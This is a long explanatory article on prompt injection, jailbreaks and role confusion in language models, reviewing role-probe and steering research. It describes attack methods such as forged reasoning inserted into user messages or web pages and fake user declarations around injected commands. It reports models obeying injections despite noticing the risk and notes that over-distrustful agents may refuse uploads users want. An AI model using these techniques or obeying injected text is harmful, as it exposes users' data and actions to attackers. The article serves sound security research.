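# Prompt injection, jailbreaks and role confusion in deployed language models: what remains unsolved

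## What are prompt injection, jailbreaks and role confusion, and how are they related?

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are attacks on language models. In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions in text from a source with little authority, such as a web page, as if someone with more authority had written them. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Role confusion is a fault in which the model treats text as though it came from a different source than its label indicates, and it can occur without an attacker. Role confusion helps to explain many prompt injections and some jailbreaks, but the three are distinct, and a defence against one may not help against another.

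### One string of text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. A chat window shows separate messages from separate speakers, but the model receives a single continuous string, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*. That string contains the application's instructions, the user's messages, tool results, and the model's own earlier replies and reasoning. Apart from what training left in its weights, the model has no other record, so if software deletes a turn from the string, the model no longer has access to it.

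Suppose a user asks an agent, a language model that acts through tools, to summarise the web page of a community garden. The user sees their request, perhaps a notice that the agent is reading the page, and then a paragraph about opening hours and the planting calendar.

Just before the model writes that paragraph, its input is much longer. The harness, the software around the model, has assembled it. The input starts with a marker for the system role and some general facts, such as the current date. A marker for the developer role follows, with the application's instructions and a description of the browser tool. Another marker introduces the user's one-line request. The model's own earlier output is next, with a few words of reasoning about the need to open the page and the command to the browser. A marker for the tool role then introduces the whole page, including its menus, cookie notice,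 opening hours, calendar, and a line telling readers to print the calendar and bring it on Saturday. The string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The page can easily be longer than everything else in the input. Ye and colleagues cut 90% of an ordinary shopping page to keep their picture of what an agent receives after fetching it readable.

The line about printing the calendar is grammatically an instruction, but the user did not give it. The agent can mention it in the summary or leave it out, but should not follow it. If the user had typed the same sentence, it would have been a request. The wording is the same in both cases, so the agent has to tell them apart by a marker that may be thousands of tokens earlier.

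These markers are called role tags, and a role is the labelled source of a stretch of text. OpenAI documents the exact format for gpt-oss, its family of openly downloadable models. Each message starts with a special token (number 200006 in the vocabulary) and the name of the role. A second special token (200008) separates this header from the content, and a third (200007) normally closes the message. Typing a tag's characters into a commercial chat window does not produce the real token, because the provider's software sanitises the input, for example by splitting the characters into several ordinary tokens.

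That keeps users from forging tags, but a genuine assistant tag still doesn't show who wrote the text, only which slot the software put it in. People who run a model on their own machines can write any tags they like. The Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, also notes that developers may send the model "assistant" messages that it never generated (OpenAI, 2025).

### How the tags came about

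Role tags began as a way to get models to answer questions, and were not designed for security. Around 2020, a model like GPT-3 that was asked "What is 1+1?" might reply "What is 2+2?", because it was only continuing the text. According to Ye and colleagues, people worked around this by typing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. The training data included many written dialogues, so an answer was the likely continuation after "Assistant:". With ChatGPT in 2022, software began inserting these labels as tags, and users could no longer edit them.

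Engineers added more roles as they needed them. *Chat Template Description*, part of the documentation for the model-training toolkit XTuner, describes system, user and assistant as the conventional set and the developer role as an addition in gpt-oss. The tool role was first used to return the results of simple function calls, and it came to carry nearly everything an agent fetches from outside. Reasoning was separated from the final answer because an answer should be clean and short, while working a problem out involves false starts and backtracking, and it is hard to train one stream of text for both. The gpt-oss format puts reasoning in a separate "analysis" channel inside the assistant role. OpenAI advises developers not to show that channel to users because it did not train the reasoning to the same safety standard as the answers.

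A tag therefore indicates who is speaking, what sort of text the model should produce next, and how much authority the instructions in that role should have, which is called privilege. Only privilege is a matter of security, and engineers added it to tags that already had other uses.

### Who outranks whom

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, system messages come from OpenAI itself and outrank every other message. Developer messages, from whoever built the application, come next, and user messages after them. Assistant and tool messages have no authority by default. Nor do quoted passages, images and attached files, whoever's message they arrive in. Above all the messages stand "root" rules, such as the ban on sexual content involving minors, which no message can override. (In older papers, and in much everyday usage, "system message" or "system prompt" means the application developer's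 instructions, the text that OpenAI now puts in the developer role.)

The instruction hierarchy is the rule that, when instructions conflict, a model should follow those from the role with higher privilege in this ranking. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full rights, whoever supplied it, and wanted models to have something like the access levels of real operating systems.

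The hierarchy applies only when instructions conflict. If a developer sets up a car-sales bot and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should do so, because the request is compatible with the developer's instructions. If the customer orders it to sell a car for a dollar, it should refuse. A model that ignored all instructions from lower roles would be very safe against injection but of little use. The hierarchy also lets lower roles change defaults. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a roast. This request generally overrides the model's default policy against abuse, because that policy has less authority than the user.

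Instructions can conflict even when no one intends harm. In one of OpenAI's test prompts, the developer limits a bot to one haiku per reply, and a user writing to a partner asks for three to choose from. The correct reply is one haiku.

Text from tools is harder to handle by rule. Wallace and colleagues assumed in their training data that any instruction on a web page was illegitimate. The Model Spec is more permissive, since users often want an agent to act on what it reads. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the conventions in the project's README file. OpenAI treats this as delegated authority and asks the model to judge from context how much authority the user has delegated. Under this approach, a file in the current project deserves more trust than a stray download, and a random web page deserves none. The model therefore has to recognise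 that a piece of text is a tool result and work out what the user would have wanted done with it.

The ranking also fits poorly with reasoning. It places the model's own words below the user's, but reasoning would be pointless if the model did not act on its conclusions. Ye and colleagues argue that in practice models trust their reasoning more than they trust the user. A ranking of instructions doesn't capture this, because reasoning steers a model through conclusions it treats as settled rather than through instructions.

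### Two attacks and a fault

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C dates the term prompt injection to 2022. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a form that expects data. He says the weakness arises when developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt and rely on a firm boundary between the two that current models do not enforce.

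It helps to ask of any attack who carries it out, through which role the text arrives, and who bears the harm.

| | Who attacks | Through which role | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The application's own user | User | Mostly the developer, whose restrictions fail or whose instructions leak |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party who controls a web page, email or file | Usually tool, sometimes user | Mostly the user, through stolen data or unwanted actions |
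| Jailbreak | The user | User | Mostly people outside the conversation, such as the targets of a scam |

The entries are typical cases. In David C's example of an indirect injection, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV so that a recruiter's screening system will approve it. This harms the recruiter and, presumably, the other applicants.

The middle column is also a simplification, because OpenAI describes the user role as the place for both what end users type and any other data that a developer wants the model to have. A user who copies an article into the chat may unknowingly paste in a hidden instruction. That instruction is tagged as user text, which is correct in the sense that the user did send it, so even a model that followed tags perfectly would be open to this attack. Under the Model Spec, the model should guess where the pasted material begins and ends, treat it as quoted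 text, and check with the user before taking any action with serious consequences.

Direct injection and jailbreaking involve the same attacker writing in the same role, which is one reason people confuse them. They differ in which rule is attacked. A developer may instruct a maths tutor to give hints and never full solutions. A pupil who talks it into solving the problem has overridden an instruction in the prompt, though the answer is harmless. A user who gets help with a phishing email from a model with no special instructions has overcome the model's training. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues observed, jailbreaks often conflict with no earlier instruction. Some papers still fit jailbreaks into the instruction hierarchy. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes them as user text that tries to override a system instruction to be safe. That description works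 if the system message contains such an instruction, or if rules learned in training count as a top tier, but otherwise it seems forced.

The terminology remains disputed. Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. His definition, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires that someone has joined trusted and untrusted text. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two widely used catalogues of security risks, OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, still class jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) counts a jailbreak as an injection only if it impersonates a role with higher privilege. This last usage is the most helpful for choosing a defence,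 because it sorts attacks by what has gone wrong in the model.

Some jailbreaks work by impersonation. The user's message imitates a system prompt, contains a made-up history in which the assistant has already complied with similar requests, or includes forged reasoning that the model mistakes for its own. Better role recognition should stop these. But Ye and colleagues consider most jailbreaks to be persuasion, in which the user supplies a sympathetic story or a pretext. Others disguise the request, for instance in a cipher or another language. In these cases the model can correctly identify the speaker as a user and still comply, so even perfect role tags would not help.

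Injection can also succeed without role confusion. A model might correctly register that a command came from a web page and still obey it, because it has not learned to apply the ranking. Ye and colleagues note that the model's output alone doesn't distinguish this failure from role confusion, so they measure its internal activity. Injection can also succeed when the user has delegated authority to a source that an attacker has since altered. In one Model Spec example, a user tells the assistant to carry out the security procedures on a company wiki, which contains planted instructions to switch off two-factor authentication. The assistant would be following tool text because the user asked it to. It should still refuse, because an IT department is unlikely to have written those instructions.

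Role confusion also occurs without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in Claude, Anthropic's model, which sometimes writes assistant text that sounds like a user's command and in later turns treats that text as a real instruction. They link to cases but give no rate, so it is hard to say how common this is. It could be serious for an agent, because people approve risky actions through the user role, and a model that mistakes its own words for the user's can in effect approve its own plans. The garden page could cause a milder accident if the agent mistook the line about printing the calendar for part of the user's request.

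### Counting successes

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves the goal. Each report needs to specify whether the rate is based on attempts or tasks, because the choice can change the figure enormously. It also needs to define the goal, which may be strict or loose. In the agent experiment of Ye and colleagues, an attack counted only if the agent uploaded a file of secrets to a remote server.

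If a test has 100 tasks with ten attempts at each, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the success rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per task, meaning the share of tasks with at least one success, is 50% if the successes fall on 50 different tasks, but only 5% if they all fall on the same five. The two rates are equal when each task gets one attempt, as in the chat experiment by Ye and colleagues, which tried each of 313 harmful requests once on each model.

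If every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In the agent experiment, ordinary injections succeeded in 0–2% of 100 attacks on every model except one, on which 26% succeeded. At 2% per attempt, an attacker would have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and an 87% chance in a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, however. Repeating an attack gains nothing if the model resists it every time, and an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

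The relevant rate depends on the threat. An attacker who plants a single instruction on a popular page gets one attempt at each agent that visits, so the expected number of victims depends on the success rate per attempt. At 2%, 10,000 visits would produce an expected 200 victims. For an attacker who wants one company's files and can keep sending emails, the relevant rate is the success rate per task, measured over as many attempts as the company's defences allow.

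## How does a model work out who is speaking?

A model works out who is speaking from the style and content of the text as well as from role tags. Users tend to write requests, and a model's reasoning has a distinctive style. In the open models that researchers have examined, such clues often outweigh the tag, so a model can internally represent a command on a web page as coming from the user. Most of the evidence comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye et al., ICML 2026). Ye and colleagues also argue that this confusion is why prompt injections succeed. Follow-up work supports that explanation for fake user commands in web pages, at least for one model, but it is still unclear whether the explanation holds for text that imitates the model's reasoning.

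### Perception, memorization and obedience

Suppose the community garden's page contained a hidden command to send the user's files to a stranger. An agent might resist because it recognizes that the command is part of a tool result, which has no authority. Ye and colleagues call this role perception, and it works however the attacker words the command. The agent might also resist because the command resembles attacks from its training. This is attack memorization, which gives little protection against new kinds of attack. Testing the agent on a fixed list of well-known attacks can't show which of the two made it resist.

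Ye and colleagues hold that a model can resist an attack only by reading the tag correctly or by remembering similar attacks, a distinction they take from Wang and colleagues (2025). That seems too strict. An agent asked to summarise opening hours could do neither and still notice that sending files to a stranger has nothing to do with its task.

When an agent follows an injected instruction, it is unclear whether it misidentified the instruction's source or identified it correctly and obeyed anyway. Researchers have found that moving instructions from one role to another often leaves a model's output unchanged, but that fits both explanations. The difference matters for choosing a fix, because a model that can't tell tool text from user text will gain little from more training on which of them to obey. Ye and colleagues built role probes to distinguish between the two explanations.

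### How a role probe works

A model processes its input in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, which reflect the token and the text before it. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the token from these numbers. A role probe predicts which role tag the token is under.

Real conversations already have tags, but a probe trained on them could score very well without learning anything about those tags. The text under user tags is mostly questions and requests, and the text under reasoning tags mostly sounds like analysis, so the probe could just learn to spot questions. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) shows a similar problem with probes that detect injections in computer-using agents. In two of the settings, a baseline that used only facts such as the step number and prompt length, and none of the model's activations,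 separated injected inputs from clean ones perfectly.

Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the text constant:

1. They took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens each from two large collections of ordinary text, C4 and Dolma 3.
2. They made five copies of each passage and put each copy inside a different tag: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool.
3. They ran all 1,250 copies through the model and recorded the activations of every token in the passages, leaving out the tags themselves.
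4. They trained a classifier at each layer to predict the tag from the activations, and mostly reported results for the middle layer.

One example in Ye and colleagues' write-up uses five copies of an advertisement for a beginners' barbecue class, each with a different role tag. The word "BBQ" has the same words around it in every copy, so any difference in its activations must come from the tag or from its position in the input. Position can reveal the role because, in many models, the assistant's answer comes after a block of reasoning. Ye and colleagues added random filler text to even out the positions.

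The classifier is linear, which means that it can only weight the activations and add them up. For a token with activations *h*, it computes a score *s*<sub>r</sub> = *w*<sub>r</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>r</sub> for each role *r*, where training sets the weights *w*<sub>r</sub> and the constant *b*<sub>r</sub>. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*s*<sub>r</sub>) / Σ<sub>q</sub> exp(*s*<sub>q</sub>)

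where the sum runs over all the roles *q*. The probability of the user role is the token's "Userness". "Toolness" and "Systemness" work the same way, and the probability of the reasoning role is "CoTness", after "chain of thought". Such a simple classifier can't do much interpretation of its own, so if it succeeds, the model must already represent the role in a fairly direct form.

### When the tags are wrong

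Ye and colleagues first tried the probe on a conversation in which gpt-oss-20b, the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss, gave a beginner advice on growing tomatoes. They scored the same words three times: with the correct tags, with no tags, and with the whole conversation inside user tags. The table shows how strongly each kind of text registered as its original role, averaged over its tokens.

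| | Reasoning, scored as reasoning | User's text, scored as user | Replies, scored as assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| No tags | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| Everything in user tags | 85% | 82% | 92% |

With correct tags, the probe separated the roles well: the user's text scored only 3% as reasoning, and the replies 5%. The scores hardly changed when the tags were removed, even though the probe had learned only the effect of tags and should then have produced noise. Putting all the text inside user tags also made little difference, and the reasoning scored only 2% as user text. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model does not represent text tagged as reasoning separately from text that sounds like reasoning. The tag and the style activate the same internal feature, and the style has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

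One conversation about tomatoes proves little, so a larger test used four models and 200 conversations whose user messages came from real people. Each model wrote its own replies, so that the assistant text would be in its usual style. Unlike the first test, it put all the text inside tool tags, to mimic an agent reading a fake user command on a web page. If tags determined the role, the user messages' Userness would have fallen to about zero.

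| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The wrong tag had even less effect on assistant text, which still scored 85–98% as assistant text. The pattern held from early layers to late ones.

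The probe has to divide 100% among the roles it knows, so a Userness of 88% means that the text resembled user text much more than it resembled the alternatives. It doesn't mean that the model is 88% sure. Switching to tool tags lowered Userness by 12 points in gpt-oss-20b, so Ye and colleagues overstate the result when they say at one point that the tag is "ignored". Tags can also change what a model does. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) changed only the role tag around a passage, and models flagged errors in the passage more often.

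The four models have 20 to 120 billion parameters and openly available weights. Outsiders can't run these probes on closed models because they have no access to the activations. Ye and colleagues say that every model they tested had a strong linear separation between user and assistant text, but that fewer had one for reasoning. They say gpt-oss-20b was especially good at separating reasoning, and the 85% figures therefore come from a favourable case.

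### System text and position

A model seems to identify system text mainly by its position. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, at the hundredth token. Untagged text at the start scored close to 100% as system text, and the score fell almost steadily with each token. The real system prompt scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. System messages normally come first, so a model can learn to rely on position instead of the tag.

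This could explain why system prompts lose priority as they get longer, because the model would no longer recognize the later parts as system text. It could also explain why swapping instructions between the system and user roles often has no effect, since the model would give authority to whatever comes first in either case.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the scores predicted behaviour, using 160 prompts in which the system and user instructions conflicted. They used the ratio of Systemness to Userness, measured before the model wrote anything, to predict whether the user's instruction would win. The AUROC was 0.74, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the user's instruction won gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case in which it lost (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Predicting from the number of tokens alone gave 0.59, so the probe adds something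 beyond length, but it leaves many of the failures unexplained. All these results come from gpt-oss-20b, and Ye and colleagues warn that system prompt training differs a lot between models.

### Forged reasoning

To test whether role confusion has consequences, Ye and colleagues put fabricated reasoning in a user's message to justify complying with a harmful request. A model that mistook this text for its own reasoning would treat the matter as already decided, instead of examining the argument as it should with outside text.

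They tried the 313 harmful requests from their chat experiment on six OpenAI models from 2025. Without the forged reasoning, and with standard jailbreaks, 0–4% of the requests succeeded. With it, about 60% succeeded on average: 17–52% on the GPT-5 family and more than 80% on o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models. On three models from Chinese developers, 74–92% succeeded. In the agent experiment with the file of secrets, where ordinary injections mostly failed, adding forged reasoning to the web page raised the success rate to 56–70%.

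Two variations help rule out persuasion. In the first, the forged reasoning gave absurd grounds for complying, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, and succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 63% for plausible grounds. In the second, another language model reworded the forgeries in ordinary prose without changing the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Replacing a single phrase typical of the model's reasoning lowered it by 19 percentage points. Style affected success far more than the quality of the argument did, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were persuading the models.

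### From score to success

Ye and colleagues then measured how strongly the forged passages registered as reasoning in gpt-oss-20b. The forgeries scored 79% on average, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning, probably because they exaggerate its mannerisms. The researchers then grouped all 626 attempts, half in the original style and half reworded, by this score. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest.

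This is weaker evidence than it looks. The forgeries in the original style had high scores and mostly worked, and the reworded ones had low scores and mostly failed. Any measurement that distinguished the two styles would show a steep rise, even if it had nothing to do with roles.

The agent experiment is more convincing because the injected command was identical in every trial. Ye and colleagues varied only the surrounding text, using 212 templates. Some included a plain-text statement that the command came from the user or from a tool, some imitated the chat formats of other models, and some were meaningless filler. The page was always inside a genuine tool tag. They measured the Userness of the command's own tokens and ran 1,000 attacks on gpt-oss-20b. The success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the highest. Templates that labelled the command as the user's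 made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness.

To check whether those templates were better attacks for some other reason, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted success from Userness and controlled for the role the template declared. Userness, measured from 0 to 1, still had a coefficient of 6.01 (standard error 1.30). Among templates that declared the same role, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness went with about 1.8 times the odds of success.

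Ye and colleagues conclude from their experiments that current models resist injections by attack memorization, but their agent data suggest a more mixed explanation. If gpt-oss-20b had relied only on recognising a dangerous command, its resistance to an identical command should have stayed about the same. Instead, the model almost always resisted when it did not register the command as user text, which looks like a kind of role perception. However, this perception depended on clues an attacker can supply.

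### Does the misreading cause the obedience?

Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), repeated the main experiments with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. He then tried to find out whether the role reading drives the model's behaviour, because a score can predict success without measuring its cause. He suggests that the reading might only be a sign of what drives the behaviour, in which case changing the reading wouldn't change the behaviour.

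He used 16 harmful questions, each with a forgery in the original style and a reworded one. He first tried steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's activations while the text stays the same. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed the CoTness score but not the success rate. At the same induced score of about 93%, the original forgeries succeeded in 75% of cases and the reworded ones in 25%. These results seemed to rule out role confusion, but a control showed that his steering method was too weak to support a conclusion either way. For the control, he built a vector from the difference between attacks that had succeeded and attacks that the model had refused. Steering with this vector should have changed the outcome if anything could, but it had little effect.

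Mogford next tried patching, replacing the activations of a successful forgery with those of its reworded version. Success fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size had the same effect, so he couldn't attribute the drop to role. About 95% of the difference between the two versions lay outside the directions that the probe uses, and within a single style the probe no longer predicted success. These two findings incline him to think that the probe's role reading accompanies success without causing it, but he tested only 16 questions on one model and doesn't claim to have shown this.

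One of the paper's authors, replying in the comments under Mogford's post, conceded that the probes measure the model's role feature downstream and that their directions are not the causal ones. The team's own steering had looked promising at first but proved unreliable. For the causal claim, the author relied on a method from economics. Economists often can't manipulate the thing they care about, so they look for something else that shifts it, called an instrument, and see whether the outcome shifts too. In the agent experiment, the instrument is the template around the command. Obedience can't have caused the score, because the score came first. A hidden common cause would have to vary with genuine role tags, respond to false declarations of role, and make the model more likely to comply. The author thinks anything that did all this would be role identity or a part of it.

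The argument works only if templates affect compliance solely through the perceived role, which isn't certain. A fake chat header may also make a command stand out from the page, or make the page seem to have ended. The author admitted that the forged-reasoning experiment is harder to defend, because rewording changes many things at once.

*Steering Role Confusion* (July 2026) tested this more directly, again using gpt-oss-20b, with a vector taken from the agent experiment. The vector was the difference between the model's average activations when the same command came with a user declaration and when it came with a tool declaration. Adding it to a command with a tool declaration raised attack success from nearly 0% to nearly 80%, and success rose steadily with steering strength. Subtracting it from a command with a user declaration reduced success to nearly zero. The researchers ran 50 trials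 at each strength and used random vectors as a control.

This experiment is the best evidence so far that the internal change produces the obedience, at least when the confusion is between user and tool text, because it changed only the activations of the command and left the words the same. The vector came from two different declarations, so it may include some of their other effects, such as making the command more prominent. The experiment covered only one model and one task. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported both this project and the original paper. The researchers did not try the same experiment for reasoning because they had no clean way to isolate a vector for its style.

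*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) supports the causal link but shows that a signal may have no influence on behaviour at the layer where a probe can read it. The paper uses "role" in a slightly different sense, to mean whether the user wants the model to carry out a piece of text ("execute this request") or only process it ("summarise this note"). A probe distinguished the two in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when the link between quotation marks and role was reversed between training and testing. A classifier given only length, position and formatting scored 0.51.

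They then took pairs of requests that needed different tools and copied only the part of the activations along the role direction from one request to the other. In layers 8 to 16 of Qwen, this never changed which tool the model chose, although the role was already readable there. In layers 18 to 22, it changed 82–98% of the choices. But both requests in each pair were genuine instructions, so the copying didn't transfer a difference in role. By layers 18 to 22, the direction apparently also holds information about which tool to call. A controlled test gives more relevant evidence. Yu and colleagues pushed activations back along the role direction, which cut the share of successful attacks from 46% to 26% with no loss on ordinary tasks.

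### Noticing an attack and obeying anyway

Some failures clearly occur even though the model is aware of the risk. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) describes an experiment by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. It covered 634 turns where an injection was present and a probe had detected the model's exposure to it. In 47% of these turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took an action that did nothing to defend against it.

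*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found a similar gap inside the network. Five models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, played a customer service agent and received a mixture of harmless questions and attempts to make them abandon the role. In Qwen3-4B, a probe could detect an attack from early layers, but interventions on the activations had almost no effect on whether the model complied until layer 19. Detecting an attack and deciding how to respond seem to be separate steps.

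A model may detect that a passage looks suspicious and still represent it as the user's words, so these results don't contradict Ye and colleagues. But they make it unlikely that every successful injection is a failure of perception.

Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, compared five internal signals on two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, using 2,000 injections per model and 1,000 harmless inputs. Their version of the role probe, which measured Systemness, distinguished successful attacks from harmless inputs better than it distinguished failed attacks from harmless inputs. Its AUROC was 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for failed ones on Qwen, and 0.80 and 0.76 on Gemma. A detector that had learned to spot injections showed the opposite pattern on Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.64 for successful attacks and 0.90 for failed ones. That may be because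 models resist the attacks that show up most clearly in their internal signals.

Role readings therefore seem to be related to an attack's success in models beyond the original four. A better signal came from measuring how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction, which reached 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma for successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest that attention works better because it is closer to the point at which injected text starts to control the reply. If so, the perceived role is one of several influences on what the model does next.

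### What distrust costs

Developers have responded to forged reasoning since the original experiments. In the June 2026 version of their write-up, Ye and colleagues say that frontier closed models can now mostly resist it. They think the models have learned to treat reasoning-like text as suspect, and to output remarks to the effect that a passage doesn't sound like their own thinking. If so, the models still judge by style, only more strictly, and an attacker can keep adjusting the style until the text passes.

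Ye and colleagues argue that this defence also has drawbacks. A model that can't tell its own reasoning from a forgery has to treat both as suspect. It must use some of its capacity to check whether its reasoning is genuine, and it can rely on that reasoning less. The reasoning also becomes less useful to people who read it to find out why the model did something, because the model may have discounted what it wrote.

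The same trade-off arises in other roles. An agent that avoids leaking files by treating every upload as suspect will also balk at uploads its user wants. The model, rather than the user, then decides what is allowed. Ye and colleagues do not measure these drawbacks, so their size is unknown. One could test the claim about reasoning by checking whether models that resist forgeries also reject their own sound conclusions more often than earlier models did.

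## Why do models lose track of roles they were not trained on?

Models lose track of unfamiliar roles largely because those roles have no tags of their own. Training covers a handful of roles, with one human and alternating turns, so software has to put text from every other source under one of those roles. The model must then tell the sources apart by order, labels and tone, and in experiments these cues often affect it more than the authority the developer intended each source to have. Models also tend to slip out of character when they play someone other than the assistant. Training plausibly causes all of this, but most of the evidence is indirect.

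### More sources than tags

Suppose the community garden's committee adopts the agent as a shared assistant. The treasurer and the secretary both write to it in a group chat. It reads a file of house rules, keeps notes from earlier conversations, sends a sub-agent (a second model that it directs) to compare seed prices, and answers suppliers' emails overnight. The gpt-oss format has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. It has no separate role for the treasurer, a note saved in March or the sub-agent's report.

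*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the shortage of roles to training data. Developers usually fine-tune chat models on conversations with one system message, one user and one assistant, and preference training then compresses people's judgments into a single score for each answer. An application with several users therefore has to put their names in front of their messages and send everything in the user role. The model receives a label such as "Treasurer:" as ordinary text, so another user can type the same label unless the harness filters it.

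The other sources have no standard place either. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, put saved notes in a user message and a project's configuration file in the system message. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, assumes that saved notes normally arrive in the system region, next to skill files, which are packaged instructions for a kind of task. If a note gives one server address for deployments and a skill file gives another, no rule determines which the agent should use. Pandey argues that a fixed ranking would work badly, because an agent that always put skill files first would ignore its user's preferences, and one that always put notes first could follow an old habit despite a security fix.

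### Applying a ranking with many levels

One remedy, proposed in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, is to write each instruction's privilege into the prompt. The paper tests this with ManyIH-Bench, a set of 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of privilege. Text markers give each instruction a number, and the prompt tells the model to follow the instruction with the lower number when two conflict. In one coding task, instructions ask for an MIT licence notice (privilege 1), an Apache notice (privilege 2) and no notice (privilege 10), so the file should carry the MIT notice. About half the tasks involve coding. For the rest, the researchers took prompts from 46 real agents and had a model insert conflicting instructions. No task involves an attacker or a disguised conflict.

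The best of the thirteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%.

These figures partly reflect strict scoring. A model passes a task only if it obeys every winning instruction, and in the coding half its program must also pass the unit tests. If a model obeyed each of six instructions 86% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would pass about 40% of the tasks (0.86<sup>6</sup>).

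The actual totals average two very different halves. Each coding task has six winning style instructions. GPT-5.4 obeyed all six in 67.9% of these tasks, or about 94% per instruction if slips are independent, and it passed 60.9% once the unit tests counted. Its overall score then implies that it passed only about 18% of tasks in the other half, which have 12.8 winning instructions on average. That is roughly 87% per instruction under the same assumption. Both per-instruction rates include instructions that had no rival, so the model may do worse on the conflicts themselves. Still, when each task has about a dozen instructions, an agent can follow most of them and break at least one on most tasks.

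The researchers estimate that a score of at least 80% is attainable because a human reviewer judged 81 of 100 automatically written checks faithful to their instructions. But this applies a per-check rate to whole tasks. A task can contain several of these checks and must pass them all, so the highest attainable score on the second half may be lower.

ManyIH-Bench puts all the conflicting instructions in a single message and states their ranking in the prompt, so it measures whether a model can apply a stated rule rather than how well it reads role tags. Applying the rule seems to take explicit reasoning, since GPT-5.4's coding score rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% with high reasoning effort. Two newer models scored lower than that on the coding half, GPT-5.6 Sol at 52.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 50.4%, though the researchers had to run both at a more random sampling setting.

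The researchers tested whether the number of levels matters by making three versions of the coding half, each with six winning instructions. The easiest had six levels and no conflicts, and the hardest had twelve levels and up to eleven conflicts. Accuracy fell by between 7 and 24 percentage points from the easiest to the hardest, depending on the model. But the total number of instructions also doubled, and a model could pass the easiest version while ignoring the ranking. The drop therefore reflects both the difficulty of resolving conflicts and the difficulty of following a longer list.

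Changing the notation had a surprisingly large effect. When higher numbers took priority instead of lower ones, with the same winners, GPT-5.4 lost 8.4 points on the coding tasks and Opus 4.6 lost 8.0. Other models improved, including Qwen3.5-122B, which gained 5.9 points. The researchers also shifted the numbers by up to three without changing their order, and between 4% and 17% of tasks switched between pass and fail. Some of that may be random variation, but a model that relied only on the order should have given much the same answers.

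### Position, role and label

In most conversations, the system message carries the system tag, comes first and reads like a policy. When a model ignores the message, any of these three cues to its authority could be responsible. Laddha and colleagues separated the cues with WHOWINS, a benchmark of 1,080 scenarios, each with up to five conflicting instructions, such as five ways of capitalising the names in a data file. They kept the wording of the instructions fixed and changed only how the instructions reached the model. They ran 14 open-weight models, twelve of them both with and without reasoning, and used code to score 1.89 million replies. The percentages below leave out replies that followed none of the conflicting instructions.

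When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first 72–95% of the time. This fell to 23–63% when each line had its own message, so splitting a message in two often reversed the outcome. Benchmarks that put every conflict in one message may therefore be a poor guide to how agents behave, because agents receive instructions across many messages.

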